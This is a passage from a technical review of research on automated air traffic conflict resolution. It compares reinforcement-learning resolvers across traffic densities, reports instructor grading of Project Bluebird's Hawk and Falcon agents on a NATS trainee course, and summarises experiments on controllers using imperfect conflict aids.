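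4. The program uses the result to adjust its estimates of how good each action is, then starts again from the new positions.

The program earns 1 point for arriving. It loses 0.5 for a loss of separation, defined here as coming within 10 km (5.4 nautical miles) of an intruder at the same level, and 1 for a near collision, defined as coming within 200 metres. It also loses points for each step taken and for distance from the destination. A run ends when the aircraft arrives, has a near collision or uses up 1,000 steps. A loss of separation does not end the run, so an aircraft that loses separation once and then arrives still scores 0.5 before the deductions for steps and distance. The reward therefore discourages breaches of the minimum but does not rule them out.

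The new part of this program is a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. The program starts with random scores for the 27 actions, refines them over ten rounds and takes the action with the highest score. Li and colleagues argue that more common methods settle on one response to a conflict, such as turning right, and have no alternative when another aircraft blocks it. A diffusion model can keep several good responses available.

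The researchers also used a curriculum, a training schedule that starts easy and gets harder. The first of its 12 stages had three intruders on one route and a separation minimum of 4.5 km. Each later stage added a route, three intruders and half a kilometre, so the last had 36 intruders and the full 10 km. The program moved up a stage when it had succeeded in at least 90 of its last 100 runs.

### Results with 24, 36 and 48 intruders

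After training, Li and colleagues tested their program and four rival learning methods in 1,000 runs at each of three traffic densities. The table gives the results for the diffusion program and two of its rivals: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, and TD3, designed for continuous actions such as turning by any angle.

| Program | Intruders | Arrived | Lost separation | Near collision | Timed out |
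|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 24 | 100% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion | 36 | 96.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Diffusion | 48 | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| PPO | 24 | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 36 | 96.0% | 8.0% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO | 48 | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| TD3 | 24 | 5.6% | 18.6% | 7.1% | 87.3% |
| TD3 | 36 | 4.4% | 23.4% | 4.6% | 91.0% |
| TD3 | 48 | 4.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% | 87.7% |

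The paper calls the arrival rate the success rate, so an aircraft that loses separation on the way can still count as a success. With 24 intruders, every diffusion run succeeded, although two in 1,000 lost separation. With 48 intruders, PPO's success rate was only 0.8 percentage points below the diffusion program's, which could be chance, but PPO lost separation almost four times as often. PPO also finished training with a slightly higher total reward. A developer who chose between the two by success rate or reward could easily miss the difference in separation losses, which matters most to a controller.

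Losses of separation also rose much faster than the number of intruders. Going from 24 to 48 intruders multiplied the losses by about 14 for the diffusion program and 15 for PPO, and by 8 and 14 for the two variants of deep Q-learning. The number of encounters should only roughly double, because the program controls one aircraft and only that aircraft's encounters with intruders count. The diffusion figure is rough because its baseline is only two runs, but all four programs evidently handled each encounter worse in denser traffic.

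Distribution shift may explain part of this, since the curriculum stopped at 36 intruders and the densest test had 48, but it can't explain all of it. The diffusion program's losses more than tripled when traffic rose by half, from 24 to 36 intruders, and both of those densities were within the curriculum's range.

TD3's failure had little to do with density, since it timed out in 87% of runs with 24 intruders, 91% with 36 and 88% with 48. Li and colleagues had to adapt it to choose between separate flight levels, and they blame the mixture of action types for its failure to learn. When they removed the part of their own program that steers it towards high-value actions, the program timed out in 85% of runs and arrived in 4%, almost the same as TD3. Because TD3 never learned the task, its results don't show how a competent resolver breaks down as traffic increases.

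Replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary single-peaked policy was more informative. Losses of separation in the densest traffic rose from 2.8% to 12.3%, which supports the argument for keeping several responses available. A separate test, which repeatedly recorded each program's first move in three difficult conflicts, also supports it. PPO mostly chose one response to each conflict, while the diffusion program spread its choices over two or more that worked.

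### Three neighbours and a predictable world

Giving the program only the three nearest intruders keeps its input small, but the nearest aircraft are not always the most urgent. An intruder 20 km behind and flying away takes one of the three places, so one approaching head-on from 40 km may be left out, although at a closing speed of 1,600 km/h it will arrive in a minute and a half. A manoeuvre that avoids all three aircraft may also lead towards a fourth, especially in dense traffic. Li and colleagues say the limit imitates the restricted awareness of a controller or an onboard system, but a controller's display shows the whole sector.

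The simulation is also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Intruders fly straight and level at 800 km/h, wind never changes an aircraft's speed, and no pilot is slow to respond. The simulation therefore has none of the forecasting errors that make real conflicts hard to predict 10 or 20 minutes ahead. Even so, aircraft lost separation in 28 of 1,000 runs in the densest traffic.

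The paper does not report how often the aircraft would have lost separation if it had flown straight to its destination. A rough calculation, which assumes that the intruders were evenly divided among the levels and flew in random directions, suggests it would have done so in about 30% of runs with 24 intruders and about half of runs with 48. On that estimate, the diffusion program prevented most losses of separation, but more than half of its successes in the lightest traffic needed no conflict resolution.

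The near-collision rates deserve less confidence than the loss-of-separation rates because the stated time step does not fit the results. Li and colleagues put each step at about 30 seconds. Successful diffusion runs with 24 intruders averaged 258 steps, which would take more than two hours. At the intruders' speed, an aircraft would cover about 1,700 km in that time, but the airspace is only 400 km wide. Either the aircraft made very long detours or the real step is much shorter. If the step is 30 seconds, two aircraft flying head-on get 13 km closer between steps, and a simulator that checks distances once per step would miss most passes within 200 metres.

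### Training in denser traffic than the test

In earlier work on drones, *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) examined how the density of training traffic affects the result. The study simulated drones over a city in 16 layers, each 50 feet deep. Most drones cruised straight ahead. The learned program controlled only the few that had to climb or descend through other layers to a new one, and it had to keep them at least 50 metres from any drone in the same layer. Like Li and colleagues' program, it received information about three other aircraft, but it put those already too close or in conflict first, then ranked the others by time to closest approach.

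The first experiment compared machine learning with a conventional method that makes the smallest velocity change needed to avoid a predicted conflict. Groot and colleagues trained a separate program for each traffic density and tested it at that density.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres, conventional | Losses of separation per 1,000 manoeuvres, learned |
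|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

Groot and colleagues conclude that learning copes better as density rises. The results at the lowest and highest densities in the table support this, since learning had nearly twice as many losses as the other method at 25 and 30% fewer at 300. The results in between fit less well, as the two methods were almost level at 150 and learning was 12% worse at 200.

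The programs did poorly in sparse traffic partly because conflicts there are rare, so most of the training examples show a drone climbing through empty air. The second experiment tested this by training programs at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 and running each at all the densities in the table. The program trained in the sparsest traffic did badly in dense traffic. It had learned to climb slowly when other drones were near, which works when the layers are almost empty but fails when they are full.

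The program trained at a density of 2,000, nearly seven times the highest test density, did best overall. It had fewer losses of separation than the conventional method at most densities and about as many at the lowest ones. It did about as well as the program trained at 300 up to a density of 150, and better above that. Groot and colleagues infer that the number of conflicts in training is not all that matters, and that the program learns something from conflicts with several aircraft at once that it does not learn from simple ones. The program trained at 2,000 also had fewer conflicts, including secondary ones, although its reward penalised only losses of separation.

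Training in very dense traffic had a drawback in sparse traffic. At densities of 25 and 50, the losses of separation that did occur were more severe, with drones coming closer together than at higher densities. The researchers do not know why, and they warn that there may be a minimum traffic density below which such a program should not operate.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, got worse results when they dropped the curriculum and trained their program in the densest traffic from the start. Its success rate with 48 intruders fell from 94.1% to 87.6%, and its losses of separation rose from 2.8% to 6.4%. But their program had to navigate to a destination as well as avoid traffic, and without the curriculum its timeouts doubled. The drones in Groot and colleagues' simulator could only move towards their target layer, so even a program acting at random would eventually arrive. A gradual start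 probably matters more when the program also has to learn to navigate, but neither result is a reason to finish training in light traffic.

### Noise in the manoeuvre and in the aircraft's position

A manoeuvre that should resolve a conflict may fail if the aircraft does not fly it exactly. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, one of the earlier studies of reinforcement learning for conflict resolution. Each scenario had 2 to 15 aircraft within a circle 50 nautical miles in radius, and exactly one conflict, due in four to eight minutes. The program proposed one complete manoeuvre for one aircraft, with a time to turn off its route and a point at which to turn back. The simulator then shifted both turning points at random, with larger shifts for manoeuvres that were longer or further ahead.

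Success meant that the manoeuvre resolved the conflict, caused no other and did not depart too far from the original route. In round figures, the success rates were:

| | 2 aircraft | 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99% | 98% |
| Noise set to 10% | 91% | 81% |

Higher density lowered performance by only one percentage point when the aircraft flew the manoeuvre exactly, but by ten points when it did not. Pham and colleagues explain the difference by mapping the safe turn-back points. With few aircraft, these points form one large area, and a small error leaves the aircraft inside it. Extra traffic breaks the area into small islands. The program can still find an island, but the same error now often carries the aircraft outside it. A deterministic test such as Li and colleagues' cannot detect this effect, so it probably understates the harm from density.

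The program's input included the exact noise level and the closest approach to every aircraft in the scenario, information that a working tool would lack. In the examples the researchers examined, the program always turned right, even where a left turn would have been better.

*Priority-based intelligent resolution method of multi-aircraft flight conflicts* (Sui, Zhou and Cui, 2024) used more realistic traffic, based on flight plans and routes around a busy Chinese waypoint in 2018. Its scenarios had 20 to 30 aircraft and several linked conflicts. The program dealt with the aircraft one at a time in order of priority, and could change an aircraft's level, speed or heading. To allow for position error, the researchers enlarged the zone around each aircraft that others had to avoid. This adds a safety margin, but it is a milder test than Pham and colleagues' random shifts, which disturbed the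 manoeuvre itself.

The program resolved every conflict in 94% of the 6,000 scenarios it had trained on but in only 85% of 1,000 new ones, even though the new scenarios came from the same airspace and the same database of flight plans. A different sector would be a harder test. The program did better with fewer aircraft, and it resolved more than half of the new scenarios with only one or two instructions. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require a 100% success rate. They did not test the effect of weather.

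### Fewer instructions, but still too many

Most of these programs steer by small corrections. A controller could not relay a 5-degree turn every few seconds, and a pilot would not welcome it. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) combines small turns into instructions that a controller might give. Its program controls two airliners and chooses among five actions: turning either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or doing nothing. A penalty for frequent instructions teaches it to issue its turns in bursts. When a burst begins, the software freezes the traffic while the program chooses further actions, until it stops or switches to the other aircraft. Seven right turns of 10 degrees, for example, become one instruction to turn right 70 degrees.

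When the program only had to keep the two aircraft on their routes, it issued an average of 113 instructions per 30-minute run without the penalty, 14.5 with the penalty, and 7.2 with both the penalty and stacking. When it also had to keep the aircraft apart, it lost separation in one of 100 runs. A similarly trained program that chose from 37 actions, including single turns of up to 90 degrees, lost separation in nine. The smaller set of actions evidently made the task easier to learn.

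But the average number of instructions rose to 81, or about 27 every ten minutes for two aircraft. The London controllers described earlier issued roughly as many in their busy period, when they had seven aircraft. Two level aircraft should need far fewer. The penalty and the stacking made the individual instructions more realistic, but the program still issued corrections far too often for a controller to use its output as advice.

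Carvell and colleagues ran their tests in one artificial sector, with both aircraft at 30,000 feet, and used the same process to generate the training and test runs. They did not vary the wind, add errors to the aircraft's positions, delay the pilots' responses or try another sector. Any of these changes could affect the results. For example, if a pilot takes 30 seconds to begin a turn, an aircraft at 450 knots flies almost 4 nautical miles in that time. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that such delays would do the most harm in dense traffic, where a late turn is more likely to miss the remaining safe space.

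### What the success rates imply for advice

The studies' headline figures are not comparable, because each counts something different:

| Study | What counts as success | Rate in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Arriving without a near collision, even after a loss of separation | 94.1% |
| Sui and colleagues | Resolving every conflict in a new scenario | 85% |
| Pham and colleagues | Resolving one conflict, causing no other and staying near the route | 81% |
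| Carvell and colleagues | Keeping two aircraft separated for a whole run | 99% |

The highest percentage comes from the test with the fewest aircraft, and the lowest from a test in which the manoeuvres were deliberately disturbed. Ranking the programs by these percentages would mostly show how difficult each test was.

These figures also do not measure the reliability of a single piece of advice. Li and colleagues' program makes hundreds of decisions in each run and can correct a poor turn at the next step. A controller who accepts one suggestion and ignores the next prevents that correction and may create a traffic situation that was absent from the program's training. Carvell and colleagues partly address this by penalising the program whenever the aircraft would come too close without another instruction, which matches the fail-safe technique that British trainees learn. Li and colleagues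 penalise only actual losses of separation, so their program can learn to rely on later corrections. Pham and colleagues' design is the closest to an advisory because it proposes and tests one complete manoeuvre.

The number of runs also limits the conclusions. When a test finds no near collisions in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. One loss of separation in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 5%. Failures in air traffic control must be far rarer than tests of this size can detect, and more runs in the same simulator would not reveal failures caused by things the simulator leaves out.

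Such tests are still useful for comparing methods under the same conditions and for finding the density at which a method starts to fail. They can also rule out bad designs with little effort, since a resolver that loses separation when the wind is perfectly known and every aircraft obeys immediately is unlikely to do better in real traffic. Success in these tests is weaker evidence than failure, and it justifies a harder simulation or a trial with controllers rather than operational use.

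### From drones to airliners

Groot and colleagues' densities are far higher than any in airliner traffic, but drones also need much less space. A fairer comparison is the share of a single flight level that lies within the separation minimum of another aircraft. If the traffic is spread evenly over the levels, that share is at most about 4% in the densest drone test and about 3% with Li and colleagues' 48 intruders. It is 14% with Pham and colleagues' 15 aircraft, which all fly at one level. By this measure, the drone tests were not unusually crowded, although the training at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile was, with a share of up to 29%.

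Manoeuvrability is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to airliners. The simulated drones could fly at 5 to 15 metres a second and turn up to 45 degrees in a single step. An airliner in cruise has a narrow range of safe speeds, and at 450 knots in a 25-degree bank its turn radius is about 6 nautical miles, which is more than the separation minimum. It therefore has to start an avoidance manoeuvre much earlier, when the forecast is less certain. So neither the loss rates nor the density at which the learned method outperformed the conventional one has a direct equivalent for airliners.

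The lesson about training is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how often conflicts appear in the training examples rather than on how a drone flies. The airliner studies fit it only loosely. Sui and colleagues' program trained with 20 to 30 aircraft and did better with fewer, but fewer aircraft also make the task easier. Li and colleagues tested their program above its training density, which is the reverse of what the drone results support. A direct test would be to train one airliner resolver at 36 intruders and another at 100, then run both at 24, 36 and 48 with wind and delayed responses. It would need to examine the lightest traffic as closely as the heaviest, because the drones' most severe losses of separation occurred in the lightest traffic.

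## Instructor grading of software agents on a controller training course

A count of losses of separation does not measure most of what instructors look for in a trainee controller. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, therefore put two programs through an adapted version of NATS's course for new trainees. Carvell and colleagues report that the programs controlled simulated traffic on their own and that instructors graded them much as they would a student.

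Hawk follows hand-written rules, and Falcon is an optimiser, which searches for the plan that scores best against a fixed formula. Neither uses machine learning, so their grades do not measure how well a learned model would control traffic. The grades do show that instructors would hold such a model to a stricter standard than keeping aircraft 5 miles apart.

### The course and the simulator

New trainees spend five months on NATS's Area Basic course. They attend classes and work through about 30 practice exercises in Medway, a fictional en route sector, giving instructions by voice to someone who plays the pilots. The exams use exercises the trainees have not seen. Those who pass go on to more advanced training before controlling real aircraft.

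Carvell and colleagues rebuilt both sets of exercises in the project's simulator, BluebirdDT. Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked and show the results to instructors, but the exam exercises stayed hidden.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes BluebirdDT, a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a real system that runs on data from it. BluebirdDT can replay recorded London traffic while a program takes over one sector. The program sends an instruction, such as a climb or a turn, and a simple simulated pilot carries it out, after a delay if the experimenter sets one. The program receives a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly in a "true" wind that the program has no access to.

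When BluebirdDT simulates real London sectors, a learned model varies how each aircraft climbs and descends, as happens in real traffic. For the course exercises, BluebirdDT instead copies the college's own simulator, which has no such uncertainty, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). Hawk and Falcon therefore took their exams with more predictable aircraft than a London controller handles.

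### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

Hawk's developers wrote its rules from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, add that Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance.

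Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of waypoints and levels. It tries many variations, shifts its search towards the best ones and repeats. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds its most efficient path, identifies the aircraft that could conflict with it and any others that could conflict with those, and then optimises the paths of the whole group together.

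### The grades

Each program took three 30-minute exams. An instructor watched each exam and wrote a report on four competencies: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning, and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level). The instructor scored each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

A certified assessor then read the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in all of them. The assessor has no fixed pass mark and usually forgives a small, isolated error but not a repeated one, though a single safety mistake can lower the grade severely.

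| Program and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan. Its instructors were less happy with its controlling, since it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. Hawk's techniques were easier to recognise, but in January it missed agreed exit levels three times. The assessor also found that its short-term plans did not always account for the wider traffic picture.

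The developers then changed Hawk's rules to find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft reached its exit level. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. It was close by the number of competencies it met, but the one it did not meet was safety.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues refer to three exam exercises in all, which suggests that Hawk was tested on the same ones twice, the second time after its developers had read detailed reports on its first attempt. Keane and colleagues say that a proper evaluation should cover all 12 versions of the college's assessment.

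Falcon has no published second grade. CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, published an account of the first test. In it, the project team blamed one agent's result on a lack of processing power, not on its logic. That agent was probably Falcon, since the team later changed Hawk's logic. If so, dense traffic could worsen the problem, because Falcon would have to optimise larger groups of aircraft at once.

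### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Falcon failed on safety even though it had no losses of separation. The assessor noted that Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Carvell and colleagues do not say which round those comments come from.

Separation is maintained if the aircraft actually stay far enough apart, and ensured if they would also have done so with a different wind, a slower pilot or no further instructions from the controller.

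Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet has to descend to 20,000, and another is flying level at 25,000 on a crossing route. In four minutes they will be within 5 miles of each other. If the first aircraft starts down now at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet below the other in three minutes, with a minute to spare. But if the pilot takes 30 seconds to begin and then descends at 1,500 feet a minute, it will need four and a half minutes, and the two aircraft will lose separation.

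To ensure separation, a controller first clears the descending aircraft to 26,000 feet, and clears it lower only after the two aircraft have passed. If the radio fails before then, the descending aircraft stays 1,000 feet above the other. The August comments on Hawk's planning praise this use of a safe initial level, so by then Hawk was doing this at least some of the time.

The difference can be written formally. Let ω be one way that events could unfold, and let *S*(ω) mean that the aircraft stay separated if they do:

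- maintained: *S*(ω₀), where ω₀ is what actually happened
- ensured: *S*(ω) for every ω in Ω, where Ω is the set of possibilities the controller should allow for

No clearance qualifies if Ω includes every imaginable event, and the two standards are the same if Ω includes only the forecast. BluebirdDT's automatic measure, technical safety, applies wide margins of uncertainty and checks whether aircraft would stay apart with no further instructions. In the exams, however, instructors made the judgement themselves.

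The stricter standard also gets more information out of a short test, because instructors can find a dangerous habit long before it causes a loss of separation. Three 30-minute runs without a loss of separation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as two losses an hour, which would be disastrous. If the comments on Hawk cover all three runs, it gave seven faulty clearances in the same 90 minutes, or about one every 13 minutes.

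### Whether the grades are trustworthy

Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree with one another. They replayed 19 scenarios in BluebirdDT, some controlled by human trainees and some by software, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently.

The mean Spearman's rho between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, agreement never came near these values.

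The two figures are not independent evidence. Apart from ties, W follows from the mean rho (ρ̄) and the number of instructors (*m*):

*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ̄) / *m*

With seven instructors and a rho of 0.59, W would be about 0.65. Random scores would give about 0.14, not zero.

This is respectable agreement for a judgement of skill, and instructors were as consistent about software as about students. But two instructors could still score the same run differently, and only one instructor watched each run in the exams. The experiment also tested only instructors' scores, so it doesn't show whether two assessors would reach the same final verdict.

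The other requirement is that the copied exercises contain the conflicts their designers intended. To check this, the researchers took the instructions that trainees had given on the college simulator, issued them at the same moments in BluebirdDT and compared the tracks:

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within limits | Mean horizontal error (nautical miles) | Mean vertical error (feet) |
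|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 | 37 |

The limits were 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the separation minimum, as instructors had suggested. The team checked by hand that the remaining aircraft neither created nor removed a conflict. The comparison left out aircraft whose instructions BluebirdDT does not support.

These errors are small enough for grading, but they measure only how closely one simulator matches another. Pepper and colleagues separately report that, for real descents by the Boeing 737-800, the learned model's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for the standard physics model. Even the smaller error, if it lasted two minutes, would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator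 is accurate enough for its intended uses.

### What the exams left out

After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the project removed or simplified several parts of the course:

- **Communication.** The programs sent commands as text. They did not have to speak clearly or catch a wrong readback, and they could instruct several aircraft at the same moment.
- **Human factors.** For a student, this covers matters such as attitude to training and recovery from mistakes. The team has left its equivalent for software to future work.
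- **Negotiation with other sectors.** The simulator supplied the agreed exit conditions in advance, and the programs did not have to resolve conflicts jointly with a neighbouring controller.
- **Doubtful surveillance data.** Aircraft without a transponder, the device that reports identity and height, appeared as though they had one. The programs did not have to verify either.
- **Wind.** Developers could switch it off if a program could not cope with it. Carvell and colleagues do not report whether it was on during the exams.

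Some of these omissions matter most in busy traffic. In the London example described earlier, controllers issued 26 clearances in ten minutes. If each took 10 seconds, including the readback, they would have filled more than four minutes of radio time. A program that can instruct every aircraft at once doesn't have this limit, so its plan may work in the exam but be impossible for a controller to deliver.

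The exams also do not show how performance changes with density or complexity. The published grades cover three exercises together, with no aircraft counts for each exercise and no comparison between easier and harder traffic. To test this directly, researchers could add increasing numbers of surrounding aircraft to the same set of conflicts and have instructors grade each version.

There is even less evidence about abnormal conditions. The college's exercises can include events such as a radio failure, but the published results do not show how either program handled one. Pepper and colleagues say that users still must set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace incursions by hand. Hawk's satisfactory grade for planning is therefore no evidence that it could plan around a line of storms.

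The safety grades are indirectly relevant to abnormal conditions. A clearance that ensures separation will keep aircraft apart even if the radio fails immediately afterwards, and whenever an agent failed to ensure separation, a radio failure might have been dangerous.

### The Future Capabilities agent

Project Bluebird has developed five agents, including the reinforcement-learning program described earlier, but has published course grades only for Hawk and Falcon. Mallard, one of the newer agents, is meant to address those two agents' weakness in safety. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as rule-based, like Hawk, but it simulates the consequences of every plan before issuing any clearance.

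Mallard first gives each aircraft its most efficient route and simulates the next hour. It repeats the simulation with different winds and slower pilots, and checks what would happen if it lost contact with every aircraft for 15 minutes. If it finds a conflict, it works through a ranked list of remedies, such as moving both aircraft sideways or sending one lower. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again to look for secondary conflicts, and it undoes the change if it cannot resolve them.

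The design assumes a future airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so the two lanes are 7 miles apart. If every aircraft stays within a mile of its lane, two aircraft in opposite lanes will always be at least 5 miles apart, whatever their timing. This removes much of the uncertainty that makes ordinary turns hard to check.

Mallard's search can fail in dense traffic because the published version allows at most three fixes in a row, including fixes for unrelated conflicts. It would fail on four separate conflicts in the coming hour unless one fix removed two of them. Developers can raise the limit, but the number of combinations to search grows quickly. With six possible fixes for each conflict, a sequence of three has up to 216 combinations and a sequence of six has up to 46,656, although Mallard skips fixes that would reverse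 an earlier one.

When the search fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller. The researchers count this outcome as a failure. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that Mallard may be unable to cope with dense clusters of aircraft. They also exclude severe weather and system failures, when people or other tools would have to take over. A controller would then receive the traffic when it is hardest to handle.

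Evidence on Mallard is limited so far, and it has not yet been tested on the course exams. Controllers who went through examples found its logic broadly similar to their own. In early tests on a few course scenarios with isolated conflicts, it found solutions that created no secondary conflicts.

### Controllers' views of Hawk and Falcon

In November 2026, Procter and colleagues reported preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned paths.

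Hawk was sometimes too cautious. It treated one aircraft as relevant because another was closing on it at 12 knots, or a mile every five minutes. The controllers thought this hardly mattered. They were also baffled that Hawk kept another aircraft on assigned headings when that aircraft could have returned to its own route. Combined with the exam results, this suggests that Hawk needs to get better at choosing which aircraft to be cautious about, and that making it more cautious everywhere would not fix its safety grade.

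The controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon. Falcon's complete plans were useful, but one controller said they were a lot to interpret, and a busier sector would put more of them on the screen. Seeing a program's reasoning did not necessarily make the controllers trust it. They often thought both programs fell short of good controlling, and one said their view grew steadily more negative as a program repeatedly failed to act early.

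Watching a program control traffic is different from taking its advice. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), based on observations of work in two British operations rooms, distinguishes between an agent that controls a sector under supervision and one that only recommends actions. In the exams, the programs had neither a supervisor to stop them nor a controller to choose among their suggestions. A controller might have rejected some of Hawk's faulty clearances. But those clearances did not lead to a loss of separation, so a controller who accepted them and judged the advice by its results would have had no reason to trust it less.

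## Experiments on traffic density and imperfect advice

Hawk and Falcon controlled traffic on their own. When software only advises, the outcome also depends on whether the controller recognises a bad suggestion, and a busy controller has less time to do so. Psychologists tested this long before anyone built a machine-learning advisory tool, using conventional conflict tools or scripted aids, in which the researchers decide beforehand when the advice will be right. Except where noted, the aids below did not use machine learning.

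Scripting the advice lets researchers control its reliability exactly, but they also choose where the errors occur. A machine-learning tool's errors would probably cluster in dense or unusual traffic, and an experiment that holds reliability constant as traffic rises does not reproduce this pattern.

### Reliable and faulty conflict aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The experiments simulated free flight, a proposal under which pilots would choose their own headings, levels and speeds and keep their aircraft apart. Controllers would manage the overall flow and intervene only if separation fell below a set value.

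In the first experiment, the conflict aid worked reliably, and the controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

The second result concerns one conflict, not the whole session. An aid can raise a controller's average detection rate and still make the controller less likely to catch the conflicts that the aid misses. Suppose a controller working by hand detects 17 of 20 conflicts, or 85%. With a probe that flags 19 of the 20, the same controller might detect all 19 but have only a 40% chance of noticing the other one. The average detection rate would rise to 97%, while the chance of catching the conflict that the probe missed would fall from 85% to 40%.

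Free flight may have made the failure harder to detect, since controllers who have not issued the clearances know less about the traffic. *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection* (Claudatos, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, in which controllers either managed the traffic or only watched it, at moderate or high density. They detected as many conflicts when watching as when managing, but at high density they detected them much later when watching.

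Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, compared the effects of misses and false alarms by a conflict probe. Twelve fully qualified controllers each worked four 30-minute scenarios in which some aircraft kept themselves apart and the controllers separated the rest. With a reliable probe, the controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately than by hand. When the probe was unreliable, they detected 25% of conflicts if its errors were misses and 50% if they were false alarms.

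The apparently large gap may rest on very few events. If each controller faced one critical conflict with each faulty probe, as the round percentages suggest, three controllers succeeded with one probe and six with the other. Even if the three were among the six, which is the assumption most favourable to a real difference, a gap of that size would arise by chance one time in four. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) call it only a marginal trend in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, an earlier conference report apparently on the same experiment. The drop in performance with either kind of faulty probe is much better supported than the ranking of the two.

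Misses may be worse because a false alarm at least makes the controller look at two aircraft, whereas a miss gives no cue, so the controller has to keep scanning as if the probe did not exist. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, also found that miss-prone systems hurt performance, and it supports tolerating more false alarms. Its alerting system gave four false alarms for every miss, and pilots did better with it both at judging conflicts and at their other task.

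That ratio may not suit a busy sector, because a controller has to consider every pair of aircraft, while a pilot cares only about conflicts involving their own. If a designer doubled the earlier 3.5% false alarm rate to avoid misses, there would be fewer than two extra false alarms with 10 aircraft but more than six with 20. The best balance between misses and false alarms therefore probably changes with density, but neither experiment varied both density and error type.

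### Faulty advisories at medium and high density

A false alert takes some of the controller's time, but a faulty resolution advisory can put an aircraft on a dangerous path if the controller accepts it. Trapsilawati, Wickens, Qu and Chen (2016) tested faulty advisories of this kind at two traffic densities in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*.

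Their 24 participants formed two groups of 12, one working in medium traffic and the other in high. Everyone worked under four conditions:

- **Manual.** The participants resolved conflicts without the aid.
- **Reliable.** The aid suggested sound manoeuvres.
- **Unreliable, with little time to recover.** Some suggestions created a secondary conflict that was soon due.
- **Unreliable, with more time to recover.** Some suggestions created a secondary conflict that was further off.

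The last two conditions differ in how long the participant has to notice and correct the problem. For example, the aid might turn REK0365 right to pass behind PRE0405, onto a heading that leads towards a third aircraft. If the third aircraft is two minutes away, the participant has to see the problem almost at once, but if it is eight minutes away, an ordinary scan of the display will probably reveal it.

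The aid improved conflict resolution and reduced workload compared with manual work at both traffic densities, even when its advice was imperfect. It did not reduce situation awareness. When the aid was unreliable, participants trusted it less but depended on it as much as before, and their performance did not suffer.

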